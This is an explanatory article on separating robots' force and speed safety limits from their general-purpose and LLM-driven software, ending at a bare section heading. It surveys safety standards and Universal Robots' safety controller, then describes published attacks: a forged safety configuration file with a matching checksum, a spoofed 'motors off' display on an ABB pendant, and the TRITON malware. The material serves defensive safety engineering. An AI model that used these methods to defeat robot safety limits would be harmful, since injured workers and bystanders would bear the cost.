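# Isolating a robot's force and motion limits from its entertainment and navigation software

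## The parts of a robot controller and what isolation must achieve

A service robot works among people, fetching things, carrying trays, cleaning or keeping someone company. Most of its software recognises speech, plays music, maps the house, plans routes and downloads updates. A much smaller set of functions limits how hard the arm pushes and how fast the base drives, and cuts power to the motors when something goes wrong. Engineers call such a robot a mixed-criticality system because some of its failures are a nuisance while others can break bones.

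Isolation means building the robot so that its force and motion limits hold whatever happens to everything else on board. The "general-purpose side" consists of the computers and software for conversation, entertainment, navigation, networking and user applications. A careful designer assumes that an attacker can take it over. The "protected module" is the hardware and software that enforce the limits.

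In *Building Secure Robot Applications* (2011), Finnicum and King imagined a robot running one app to fetch coffee and another to pretend to be a Labrador, and asked how to secure such apps. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety and fewer concern cybersecurity. Whether a force limit still holds after a break-in is a question for both fields.

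### From a spoken request to the motors

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring the glass from the kitchen table. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots that take orders through a large language model, describes what happens next. A planning module combines the request with camera data and produces a list of steps. A translation module turns the steps into instructions the hardware can run, and the motors carry them out. The perception system then sends the result back to the planning module, which can correct the plan if the gripper missed the glass.

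Most of a robot controller's parts translate tasks into motor current. For the drive to the kitchen, navigation software produces a stream of velocity commands that specify forward speed and turning rate. For the reach, a motion controller calculates where each joint should be from moment to moment. Both streams go to the motor drives, the electronics that supply current to each motor. The current determines the motor's torque, and torque at the joints produces force at the hand.

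Some makers now use learned networks for nearly the whole control chain. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid in which one network interprets language and sets goals, another turns camera and touch data into joint targets 200 times a second, and a third issues actuator commands 1,000 times a second. That third network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers can't read its 10 million parameters the way they could read that code, so any limit that must hold regardless of what the network does has to be enforced below it.

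A designer can put a limit at any of these stages, and what the limit can do depends on the stage. At the planning stage, it can reject a whole plan. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, call this a decision gate. Context matters at this stage because, as they point out, a filter that checks only physical quantities cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous. However, there is no force to measure until the robot starts to carry out the plan.

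Lower in the controller, where commands are numerical, the widely used open-source navigation package Nav2 has a *Collision Monitor* that filters velocity commands on their way to the base. When enough sensor points fall inside a zone around the robot, the filter slows or stops the robot. According to the documentation, the filter runs on the ordinary computer, works with any kind of sensor, and has no hard real-time safety certification.

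Force limits belong at a still lower level. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* describes a research robot, a mobile base with a telescoping arm, whose lowest level of firmware caps each motor's torque. Below that firmware there is only the power, which a relay or an enable line switches on or off. Less software can get around a limit at a lower level, but that limit can also take less into account. For example, a torque cap works the same way whether the robot's hand holds a sponge or a knife.

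### Requesting a motion and granting it

In this architecture, the general-purpose side can request any motion, but only the protected module can grant one. The arm therefore presses no harder than the module allows, whether the planner is working well, malfunctioning or under an attacker's control.

The idea comes from computer security, where designers had long used one small component, the security kernel, to control access to secrets. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could secure properties such as safety, and concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", cases where a system does something it should not. Pressing on someone's chest with 300 newtons is a fault of commission. A kernel that can only refuse commands can do little about faults of omission, such as failing to catch a person who stumbles. In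 the 1990s, *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* described an attempt to build on Rushby's proposal with a general safety kernel, a small part of the software that is solely responsible for safe operation.

Kim and colleagues argue that safety training, which some propose instead of isolation, creates no boundary between the model's decision and the motor. They grant that training improves typical behaviour, but when the model handles a situation badly, nothing else prevents the motor from carrying out the model's decision. This argument seems right for force and speed, where a simple numerical limit is enough. It is weaker for the knife, where the robot can stay within those limits and still do something unsafe.

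In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) state as an assumption that task software may fail but must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism. A real robot must meet several conditions for that assumption to hold.

The module must control every path to the motors. It is easy to miss one, because robots often have more than one kind of motor link. On an older Stretch model, according to Hello Robot's *Stretch Body Guide*, commands for the base, arm and lift wait in a queue until the program releases them together, while the head, wrist and gripper servos use a different protocol and move immediately. A module that guarded only the queue would not limit the head, wrist or gripper. The designer can route every command through the module or give the module control of motor power instead. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a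 design for sharing one chip between control and applications, takes the second approach. Its separate safety cell controls the motor-enable lines, the brake relays and the emergency stop, and can halt the robot whatever commands are on the motor network. Controlling power makes it easier to cover every path, but a relay can only stop an arm, not make it push more gently.

The general-purpose side must also be unable to change the module's code or its safety configuration, which stores the maximum force, speed and so on. The older model of Hello Robot's Stretch enforces a force limit in the right place but lets general-purpose software change the settings. Its arm stops when the contact force passes a threshold, 50 newtons by default. The factory settings file is read-only, but a user file overrides it, an ordinary program can pass a new threshold along with a motion command, and several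 safety features can be switched off in the settings. Hello Robot makes Stretch as an open platform for researchers, warns that changes could allow unsafe speeds and forces, and does not certify the current model for home use. However, an attacker who takes over the general-purpose computer can make the same changes as a researcher.

Setting the values permanently at the factory would solve this but make many robots useless. Yen and colleagues rate the parts of a robot by how much they affect safety and how often people retune them, and force limits score high on both. So people need a way to change the limits, and that mechanism must be guarded as carefully as the motors. Tsai and colleagues therefore put every rule update, as well as every path to an actuator, inside the trusted boundary.

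The module needs processor time and electrical power that other software cannot take away. An arm moving at one metre a second travels a millimetre between checks that run 1,000 times a second. If other software delays the check for a tenth of a second, the arm travels ten centimetres. The usual defence is a heartbeat, a regular signal that some part of the robot monitors. If the signal fails to arrive, that part goes to a safe state, often a stop with motor power removed. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the software emergency stop for the four-legged robot Spot, requires each registered endpoint to check in within a set time. A heartbeat protects well only if that time is short, but the permitted maximum for the endpoint whose messages the firmware verifies is 65,530 seconds, a little over 18 hours. Stopping is also not always safe, because a walking robot falls over without motor power.

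False inputs are a subtler problem, because an intact module can still allow the wrong motion if it acts on them. Force limits have an advantage here because motor electronics can measure the current used to estimate force. Stretch estimates contact force this way, although Hello Robot warns that the values in newtons are approximate. The distance to a person usually comes from cameras and recognition software on the general-purpose side. Unless the module has its own sensors, a limit such as "slow down when someone is within a metre" therefore depends on that software, even though the limit is supposed to keep working when the software fails.

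Finally, it must be possible to check the isolation. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold, and it tends to grow. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots under language-model control, lets the planner supply information but never create authority. Its trusted base still has nine entries, including a key store, a clock, a state estimator and an emergency controller, and its formal guarantees no longer hold if an attacker compromises the authorization gate. Relying on an operating system makes the list far longer. In MontaVista's *Why We Are Moving Away from Xen and Hypervisors for Safety*, an engineer at an embedded-Linux vendor gives the opinion that the Linux kernel by itself cannot reach the low failure rates that safety-critical systems need, partly because current tools cannot find all its timing bugs.

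### Why makers share one computer, and three ways to divide it

Giving the limits their own computer would meet most of these conditions, and robot makers have traditionally done something similar. Yen and colleagues describe using small microcontrollers to run the motors and separate Linux machines to handle perception. But as a robot gains more cameras, a neural-network accelerator and a network link, each new board costs money, adds weight, drains the battery and needs cables and connectors that can fail. Replacing several boards with one powerful chip saves money, weight and power, but it puts the music player on the same chip as the force limit.

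Separate processors still provide the strongest isolation. Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022) shows the traditional layout, with applications on one processor and safety checks on two others that have their own data, clock and power paths. An attacker who controls the application processor cannot access the safety processors' memory. The application and safety processors still share the link that carries commands and settings between them, and usually the battery.

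Partitions on one chip provide weaker isolation. A partition is a set of processor cores, memory and devices reserved for one body of software. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, enforces the borders between partitions, and with static partitioning it fixes them at start-up. The isolation therefore depends on the hypervisor. The partitions may still compete for cache space, for bandwidth to main memory and for what Yen and colleagues call thermal headroom, the heat the chip can shed before it must slow down. That competition can violate the condition on time even if no software accesses another partition.

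The cheapest way to isolate the safety software is to run it as separate processes under the same operating system as the other software. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an example from nuclear inspection, in which a verified safety system oversees an unverified autonomous controller. In the prototype, both ran on the same hardware and shared some packages of ROS, the open-source framework in which much robot software is written. The design allows for separate hardware and redundant sensors, which would be a much stronger arrangement, but in the prototype both systems depend on one kernel. Linux normally prevents one process from accessing another's memory, but anyone with root access (full control of the operating system) can stop the safety process or change its settings. Patches that make Linux respond faster don't fix this weakness.

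### Measuring how often a safety function fails

Functional safety, an engineering discipline that long predates robot apps, deals with control systems that people rely on to keep a machine from hurting them. The standard ISO 13849-1, as quoted by the component maker IDEC, defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Force limits and emergency stops both qualify.

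ISO 13849 grades these functions by performance level, from a to e. The designer first determines the required level from the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives the example of a circular saw whose blade must stop when someone opens the door. The function must meet level d because the injury could be fatal, people open the door from time to time, and the blade is in plain view. The designer then must show that the whole function, from sensor to motor switch, fails dangerously no more often than the level allows.

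| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

A dangerous failure is the loss of the protection, such as a force sensor that sticks at zero. It hurts nobody until the robot next pushes too hard. The rates are low for one machine, since a million hours is 114 years. But a fleet of 10,000 robots running around the clock accumulates 87.6 million hours a year, so at level d it would lose between about 9 and 88 safety functions annually.

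Single parts rarely reach such rates, so designers use two channels. A channel is a complete path of sensor, logic and output that can carry out the safety function alone. A channel that fails dangerously once in 50 years on average has about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, which is within the band for level c. In Lundteigen's account of the standard, two such channels that monitor each other can reach level d, because a fault in one leaves the other working and the cross-check reveals the fault before a second one occurs. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) cites level d with a dual-channel structure as the requirement for industrial robots under the edition of the robot standard it used.

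The same guide shows why designers may want to share hardware. Both channels can have their own chips, one can move to a processor that also handles computing or communication, or both can move to such processors, which removes the need for the extra chips.

### Faults and attacks

The arithmetic for two channels works because their faults are mostly independent. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken at a given moment, both are broken together one time in a million. Heat or a voltage spike can disable both at once, so the standard requires designers to guard against such common causes. An attacker can also make both fail deliberately. If both channels run the same code and that code mishandles a particular message, sending that message to both is certain to defeat them, however unlikely they are to fail together by chance.

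Design errors, which the field calls systematic failures, have no meaningful rate per hour, because the same conditions trigger a bug every time. The standard addresses them with a written safety plan, a precise specification, and reviews and tests at each stage of the software. This makes bugs rarer, which also helps against attackers, because they need bugs. But testing mostly covers the inputs that a working robot is likely to meet. If a force check fails for a single value of a 32-bit number, random inputs would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, but an attacker who has read the code can send it on the first try.

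The Jiao design attaches a checksum to every message that crosses between its partitions. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in 4.3 billion, but it does not prevent forgery, because the formula is public and uses no secret key. An attacker who can write messages can compute the right checksum for a false one, and the receiver will not detect the forgery. Preventing this requires cryptography or a boundary the attacker cannot write across.

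*Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers' association DGUV, notes that the standard's current edition excludes IT security from its scope, although IT security can affect safety functions, and that its software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. The edition allows only authorised persons to set safety parameters through software, but it barely addresses the risk of an intruder using an authorised person's computer. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, adds rules on cybersecurity, autonomous machines and the safe use of AI.

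## A collaborative arm with a separate safety controller

Factories already use robots with a separate safety controller. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sells six-jointed collaborative robots, or cobots, that can work beside people without a fence. In each control box, a standard controller runs the programs and the touchscreen, while a safety controller enforces the limits on force and motion. The arms don't chat or play music, but the standard controller has Linux, a network connection and plug-ins from other companies, so it has many of the weaknesses of a service robot's general-purpose side.

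Universal Robots' *UR7e User Manual* (2026) describes a typical collaborative arm that weighs 20.7 kilograms, reaches 850 millimetres from its base and lifts up to 7.5 kilograms.

### Two controllers and what passes between them

The standard controller has two main programs, PolyScope and URControl. Universal Robots' *URCap*, a guide for plug-in developers, describes PolyScope as the graphical interface that hosts plug-ins and lets people build and run robot programs. URControl is the real-time program that converts a robot program into joint commands. The robot's administrator password also gives root access to its Linux system, so anyone who has it controls the standard side.

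The safety electronics have their own circuit board. For an earlier generation of arm, Universal Robots' *Service Manual UR3* (2021) describes replacing the motherboard and the Safety Control Board as separate jobs. The company's current *e-Series Service Handbook* (2026) still lists a Safety Control Board, with its own fuse and indicator lights. This is close to the traditional layout of separate processors that Texas Instruments describes, and it means taking over Linux does not by itself put an attacker's code on the safety board.

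The standard controller plans the motion and normally keeps the arm within its limits by slowing or stopping it early. The safety controller monitors the result and steps in if the arm exceeds a limit. A compromised standard controller could omit its early stops, and the arm would then depend on the safety controller alone. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the company uses "protective stop" for stops that are not safety-related, whereas the robot standard uses the term for a safety-related stop.

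Settings also cross the boundary. To change a limit, someone enters a safety password in PolyScope and edits the value while the arm has no power. PolyScope then displays the new configuration for confirmation, along with a checksum calculated only from the safety settings, so operators can spot a change. These precautions work well against mistakes and unauthorised colleagues, but less well against an intruder with root access, who could try to forge the configuration that reaches the safety controller.

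Some signals reach the safety controller without passing through PolyScope. For example, an installer can connect a light curtain or laser scanner to a safety input to detect people nearby. The input can stop the arm or switch it to a stricter set of limits called Reduced. Switching can take up to 500 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at one metre a second could travel half a metre, so the scanner has to detect people early enough to allow for that.

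### Why one limit is not enough

Users can adjust all the limits below. Universal Robots gives each one a tolerance, because the safety controller's measurements and reactions are not perfect.

| Limit | What it restricts | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | The angle of each joint | 5° |
| Joint speed | How fast each joint turns | 1.15° per second |
| Tool speed | How fast the tool and elbow move | 50 mm/s |
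| Force | How hard the tool and elbow press | 25 N |
| Momentum | The moving robot's mass times velocity | 3 kg·m/s |
| Power | How fast the arm does mechanical work | 10 W |
| Stopping time | How long a stop takes | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | How far the tool or elbow travels while stopping | 40 mm |

Small joint tolerances can matter at the tool, since a 5° error at the shoulder of a fully extended UR7e moves the end of the arm by about 7 centimetres. To keep the tool out of an area, users can define safety planes, which are invisible walls with a tolerance of 40 millimetres.

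Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* defines the tool force limit in terms of clamping, where the arm traps part of someone's body against something else. In a sudden collision, the force can peak before a controller can react, so the speed and momentum limits must ensure that the arm is already moving slowly enough when it hits. DGUV notes that force monitoring normally needs speed monitoring as well, because the robot keeps moving during the system's reaction time.

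Electronics360's *What is force limiting in cobots?* (2026) reports that halving the speed can reduce impact force by more than half, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. A simple model predicts a smaller reduction. If the body part acts as a spring of stiffness k, and the colliding masses act as one effective mass m moving at speed v, the energy ½mv² compresses the spring and the peak force is v√(mk). Halving the speed therefore reduces the energy by three-quarters but the force by only half.

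The power limit covers sustained pushing at speed. Power is force times speed, so a power limit alone would allow very large forces at low speeds. Universal Robots' recovery mode, in which people can move an arm back inside its limits after a violation, has fixed limits of 80 watts and 100 newtons. At a tenth of a metre a second, 80 watts would allow 800 newtons, so the force limit protects people at that speed. Recovery mode switches off the limits on joint position, tool position and tool orientation, because otherwise nobody could move the arm back.

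The stopping limits work by reducing speed in advance. If a user sets the stopping time to 300 milliseconds, the arm moves only at speeds from which it can stop in that time. An arm that brakes steadily from one metre a second to a stop in 300 milliseconds travels 15 centimetres. The safety controller continuously monitors whether the arm can stop within the set limit, and the company says users of either stopping limit don't need to do periodic manual stopping tests.

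The arms have one limit that users can't change. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes an internal torque limit for each joint as a factory setting. This limit is probably too loose to protect a hand, since the joints need enough torque to lift the arm and its load, but a forged user configuration should not alter it.

### Three ways to stop

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses motor power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses motor power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps motor power.

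Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety system detects a fault. This makes sense because a controlled stop relies on motors and electronics that may have caused the problem. The emergency stop button triggers category 1. A light curtain connected to the safeguard input triggers category 2, which keeps the arm on its planned path so it can resume once the person has left.

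The emergency stop also cuts power to the tool connector, so a gripper that needs electricity to hold an object may drop it. A safeguard stop leaves the connector powered.

A stop can also leave someone trapped. When the power is off, brakes hold the joints, and rescuers have to push or pull the arm hard enough to make the friction clutches in those brakes slip. Universal Robots states that freeing a clamped person this way takes at least two people. It is reasonable to expect two people to be available in a factory, but someone who lives alone with a robot may have nobody to call.

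### The back-off after a force violation

If someone is trapped, the best response is for the arm to move away. When Universal Robots' arms exceed the force limit, they back off to the position they were in before the violation. The safety function stops the arm, but the company states that the standard controller performs the back-off and that the back-off is not part of the safety function.

The safety controller waits a fixed time before it starts the stop, and this wait counts as part of its response time. A limit violation leads to a category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors, so the back-off presumably has to happen during the wait.

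If an attacker controls the standard controller, the safety controller can still stop the arm, but nothing guarantees that the arm will first move away from the person. Even if the force limit works as specified, the arm could stop with someone's forearm pinned to the workbench, and that person would need help to get free.

There are good reasons to leave the back-off outside the protected module. A safe retreat depends on what is behind the arm, which may be another person, and a movement is much harder to verify than a stop. Failing to back off would also be one of Rushby's faults of omission. For a household robot, though, releasing a trapped person seems important enough to build at least a simple version of the back-off into the protected module, such as letting the joints go slack where gravity would not pull the arm down onto the person.

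### From force at the tool to torque at the joints

People choose the force limit in newtons at the tool, but the motors produce torque at the joints. In Universal Robots' *Force Limits*, the company explains that its safety system continuously calculates how much torque each joint may use while the tool and elbow stay within their force limits. The usual formula for this conversion is:

τ = Jᵀ F

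F is the force at the tool, and τ is the list of joint torques that balance it. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint speeds to the tool's velocity, and Jᵀ is its transpose, with rows and columns swapped. The formula follows because, without friction, the power the joints put in equals the power that comes out at the tool. If q̇ stands for the joint speeds, the tool's velocity is J q̇, so τ · q̇ = F · J q̇. Since this must hold for every set of joint speeds, τ = JᵀF. A real controller has to account separately for the additional torques from gravity and acceleration.

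Take a flat arm with two links, each 0.4 metres long. Let q₁ be the shoulder angle and q₂ the elbow angle, with q₂ = 0 when the arm is straight. For a force with components Fx and Fy, the formula gives:

shoulder torque = −0.4[sin q₁ + sin(q₁ + q₂)]Fx + 0.4[cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂)]Fy

elbow torque = −0.4 sin(q₁ + q₂)Fx + 0.4 cos(q₁ + q₂)Fy

When the arm is stretched out along the x-axis, both joint angles are zero. A force of 150 newtons at right angles to the arm then produces a torque of 0.8 × 150 = 120 newton-metres at the shoulder and 0.4 × 150 = 60 newton-metres at the elbow.

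If the elbow is bent to 90° and the same 150 newtons are applied along the second link, the shoulder carries 60 newton-metres and the elbow carries none, because the line of the force passes through the elbow joint. A controller that monitored only elbow torque would not detect that the hand was pressing with 150 newtons.

An almost straight arm is more dangerous. If the elbow is 10° away from straight, the line from the shoulder to the hand passes only 3.5 centimetres from the elbow joint. A push along that line has little leverage on the elbow, so 60 newton-metres of elbow torque can produce about 1,700 newtons at the hand. To keep the force below 150 newtons, the controller would have to hold the elbow torque to 5.2 newton-metres. A torque error of one newton-metre would change the force by 29 newtons.

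Universal Robots names two exceptions to its force limit. The first occurs when the arm stretches out, where what the company calls the knee-joint effect can produce high forces away from the base at low speeds. The second occurs when the tool is close to the base and moves around it, because the short lever arm turns a modest torque into a large force. A torque of 60 newton-metres at the base joint gives 75 newtons at a distance of 0.8 metres but 300 newtons at 0.2 metres. On the UR7e, the company warns of pinching when the first wrist joint is at least 750 millimetres from the base and the arm moves outward or inward, and when the arm moves around the base within 200 millimetres of it. It recommends removing obstacles from these areas or using safety planes and joint limits to keep the arm out.

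The calculation depends on accurate joint positions. If the elbow is 10° from straight but a faulty sensor reports 20°, the controller would allow 10.4 newton-metres at the elbow. Even if it enforced that limit exactly, the hand could press with about 300 newtons instead of 150.

Incorrect tool dimensions can also make the limits inaccurate. If the settings describe a tool 0.2 metres longer than the real one, the controller overestimates the leverage, and in the stretched-out example the limit of 150 newtons would allow about 188. If the real tool is 0.2 metres longer than the one in the settings, its tip moves 25 per cent faster than the controller calculates when the shoulder turns. The protected module therefore needs position sensors that the general-purpose side cannot falsify, and it must store the tool dimensions as carefully as the force limit.

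Payload is harder to protect, because it changes whenever the robot picks something up. An undeclared two-kilogram object loads the joints like an extra downward push of about 20 newtons. On Universal Robots' arms, an ordinary program can set the payload as it grips and releases objects. A protected module that used that value to calculate force would be relying on the software it was supposed to guard against, unless it checked the value against its own measurements.

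### One dangerous failure in 634 years

Universal Robots' safety functions meet performance level d with a category 3 structure under ISO 13849 (unrelated to the stop categories), in which no single fault can lead to the loss of the safety function. The company states that each function's rate of dangerous failure is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to an average of at least 634 years of continuous operation between dangerous failures.

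For a single arm running day and night for ten years, that means at most about a 1.6 per cent chance of losing a given function. The rate also covers only the robot's own part. If an installer connects a scanner with a failure rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, the combined rate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and the average falls to about 408 years.

The number excludes design errors, which have no meaningful hourly rate. Universal Robots (2021) warned in a safety notice that arms running either of two software versions could move unexpectedly if used with a certain type of teach pendant (the handheld control panel) and an external switch for selecting the operating mode. The movement also required other conditions, such as no protective device being connected to the safeguard input.

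The number also excludes attacks and incorrect settings. If someone enters a force limit of 250 newtons for a job that requires 100, the safety function will reliably enforce the higher limit.

### Where the contact limits come from

The integrator, who fits the arm with a tool and puts it to work, chooses the values. Universal Robots requires the integrator to carry out a risk assessment first, and recommends the least restrictive force limits that the assessment permits, because the joints may need the extra torque.

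The usual starting point for setting force limits is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, which has less authority than a full standard. According to Electronics360, its limits cover 29 areas of the body and are based on tests of about 100 people that measured when contact began to hurt. The limits for the hand are 140 newtons for sustained pressure and 280 newtons for a brief impact. For the abdomen, they are 110 and 220 newtons.

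The 25-newton tolerance is a large fraction of these values. To be sure of keeping the force on a hand within 140 newtons, an integrator would need to set the limit at 115 newtons. For the abdomen, the setting would be 85 newtons. Recovery mode has a fixed limit of 100 newtons, so with the tolerance the force could reach 125 newtons, which is above the sustained limit for the abdomen.

The specification also sets separate limits for pressure, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. DGUV notes that monitoring force can also control pressure, but only if someone accounts for the shape of the edges that might touch a person. A force limit that is safe for a rounded plastic housing may not be safe for a sharp tool.

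The third edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself and makes explicit the safety function requirements that the previous edition left largely implicit. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool and the workplace, and incorporates the guidance on contact from ISO/TS 15066. The division matters because an arm's maker can certify how reliably the arm enforces a limit, but only someone who has seen the whole application can judge whether the limit is low enough.

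The data behind the limits are a weak point for robots in homes, because the volunteers were healthy adults and the limits were meant for workplaces. A force that a factory worker would find merely uncomfortable may injure a child or a frail person with thin skin and brittle bones. A household robot can use the same kind of safety controller, but its makers would need lower limits or better evidence.

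### What the safety controller does not protect

Universal Robots states that its safety system does not protect the end effector (the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm) and does not monitor it or its cable. A gripper with its own motor can crush a finger while the arm stays still and within every limit. In the terms of the previous section, the gripper is a path to a motor that the protected module does not control.

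Universal Robots classes an arm without a tool, or end effector, as partly completed machinery, and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, treats the arm as a robot system only once it has one. The integrator then has to assess the tool's hazards, such as sharp edges and objects that fly out of a weak grip. Universal Robots also lists unauthorised changes to the safety settings among the hazards the integrator should consider.

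Some safety limits don't cover the whole arm. Safety planes apply only to the elbow and to defined points around the tool, so another part of the arm may cross a plane without triggering a stop. The three wrist joints need their own safety function, which limits their torque so that they don't trap someone between the wrist and the lower arm. This function is on by default, but recent software lets users disable it for jobs that need a stronger push. The wrist joints can then exceed the tool and elbow force limits.

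Universal Robots intends its arms for industrial use and prohibits medical and rehabilitation uses, any use near patients, and lifting or carrying people. A company that built one of these arms into a care robot could keep the separate safety controller, but the company itself would have to show that the robot was safe.

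## Attacks through the path that configures the safety controller

The safety controller in a collaborative arm enforces the limits in its safety configuration, whoever wrote them. If an intruder raises the speed limit from 250 millimetres a second to 1,500, the controller will enforce the new limit, and the arm can then hit someone six times as hard, based on a simple spring model of a collision. The path used to set the limits is therefore part of the isolation boundary.

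Makers can't simply remove the configuration path, because users need it. For *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues surveyed people who work with industrial robots. Only 20 replied, but 60 per cent of them had needed to customise their robots' safety measures.

### A forged file on an earlier cobot

The security company IOActive (2017) published an attack on the UR3, UR5 and UR10, the previous generation of Universal Robots arms. The attacker needed only a network connection to the robot. A programming error in one network service gave root access to the control box's Linux system, where a file held the safety configuration. The values in that file overrode the general limits, the joint limits, the safety planes and the settings for safety inputs such as emergency buttons. The attacker replaced the file, restarted the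 robot to load the new values, and moved the arm through another service that did not check who was sending commands.

PolyScope requires a safety password to edit the limits, but the attacker bypassed it by changing the configuration file directly. Installers often write the configuration's checksum on the hardware so that anyone can later check that the settings have not changed, but IOActive made the forged file produce the same checksum as the genuine one.

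Ordinary write requests over the robot's industrial network protocol could not change any safety setting, but an attacker with root access could bypass this restriction.

IOActive's written account names only one test platform, the vendor's simulator, which ran the robot's real control program. The test is good evidence that an attacker could take over the Linux side and forge the file, but weaker evidence about the safety electronics. A simulator on a PC has no separate safety board like the one the robot-security company Alias Robotics found in a UR3 controller of that generation. The real board would probably have accepted the forged limits, because legitimate ones also came from PolyScope on the Linux computer. IOActive describes the arm swinging wildly and links to a video, but its text does not identify a physical arm on which the forged limits took effect.

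The danger would be serious if they did. IOActive cites a study from the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal that found a slow-moving UR5 has more than enough force to fracture a skull.

Later tests on the same generation did use hardware. Alias Robotics' *Penetration Testing Universal Robots* describes a week of testing in which the company's researchers made 81 security flaws public. One attack overloaded the control computer and, when repeated on a real robot, made the arm move erratically. The researchers do not report changing any safety limits. This result is less troubling than a forged configuration would be, because a separate safety controller exists to contain erratic motion.

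IOActive had told the manufacturers about its findings in January 2017. By the time it published the details in August, Rethink Robotics had fixed the flaws in its cobots but Universal Robots had not, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*. The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) states that the flaws still affected most robots from Universal Robots in 2021.

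### An industrial arm with a hardwired safety board

Quarta and colleagues ran their attacks on a real ABB IRB140, a six-jointed robot arm that carries up to six kilograms and works inside a cage. The set-up cost about $75,000, including the controller, cage and installation.

The controller's main computer interprets the robot's program and plans its movements. An axis computer runs the motors' control loops, and a contactor unit switches motor power on and off. The operator uses a teach pendant with a touchscreen, an emergency stop and a dead-man switch, which the operator must hold down while moving the robot manually.

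The safety board, which ABB calls the panel board, consists mostly of relays and simple circuits, and users cannot program it. The emergency stop and the dead-man switch are wired to this board, so they don't depend on the pendant's software.

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took over the main computer across the network without knowing a valid password. That gave them a way into the pendant and the axis computer, which download their software from the main computer at start-up and do not check for a signature. In the slides for their talk, *Breaking the Laws of Robotics*, they write that the components "blindly trust" the main computer.

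They described five classes of attack, but did not carry out all of them on the robot.

| What the attacker changes | Possible consequence | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameters | The arm leaves its path or becomes unstable | Halved one parameter on the real robot, which shifted its path by less than 2 mm |
| Calibration | Joints move unexpectedly because the controller has their positions wrong | Prepared false calibration files but did not start the robot |
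| Program | The robot makes defective products or does a different job | Showed that an attacker could load new programs |
| Displayed state | The operator approaches a robot that can move | Made the pendant show "motors off" while the motors were on |
| Actual state | The robot changes mode without the operator knowing | Studied the software of another ABB robot, the YuMi, without access to the robot itself |

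The researchers expected the calibration attack to drive the motors past their physical limits and possibly destroy the arm. They showed the files to a technician who normally operated the robot, and he agreed.

The researchers report no way to reprogram the panel board, so an operator could still halt the robot with the emergency stop. But after reading the code of the software that supervised speed and position, they concluded that an attacker could bypass its checks by changing the logic on the main computer. Some safety-critical settings were in encrypted files, but the controller derived the keys from the file names and sometimes from the files' contents. Anyone who had studied the software could therefore decrypt a file, change it and encrypt it again.

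The hardwired board thus protected the ability to stop the arm but did not detect when it was moving too fast, so someone had to notice and press the emergency stop. The false display makes that less likely, because an operator who reads "motors off" has no reason to keep a hand near the button.

The YuMi is more worrying in this respect because it is a cobot that works without a cage. Its operator switches between manual and automatic mode on a software panel on the teach pendant, whereas the IRB140 uses a physical key. If an attacker who controlled the pendant could change the mode, the arm could start moving at full speed beside a worker who believed it was in manual mode.

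ABB fixed or mitigated all the flaws the researchers reported. *Rogue Robots*, the companion Black Hat paper, singles out the company for readily welcoming the researchers' suggestions.

### A plant's safety controllers, attacked from an engineer's computer

Researchers carried out the attacks on robots so far, but in 2017 criminals or spies attacked the safety controllers of a working industrial plant. Pogliani and colleagues (2019) describe the malware, known as TRITON or TRISIS, as targeting a safety instrumented system in the Middle East. Such a system is roughly a plant's equivalent of a cobot's safety controller. It monitors conditions like pressure and temperature and shuts the process down before they become dangerous.

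The plant's safety controllers were separate from the computers that ran the process, but the attackers took over the workstation that engineers used to program them. From there, they sent new code to the controllers using the same protocol as the genuine engineering software. The controllers had a physical key switch to block such changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed programming.

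Each controller had three redundant processors that checked one another. A check between them failed, the controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation into the shutdown uncovered the malware. The redundancy was meant to catch random faults, so if the attackers had loaded consistent code into all three processors, the checks would presumably have passed.

TRITON closely resembles IOActive's attack. In both cases the safety controller had its own hardware, and the attacker went through the computer that was supposed to configure it. TRITON went further by changing the controller's code as well as its settings, so an attacker could remove a limit altogether.

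### A 2026 flaw in the current software

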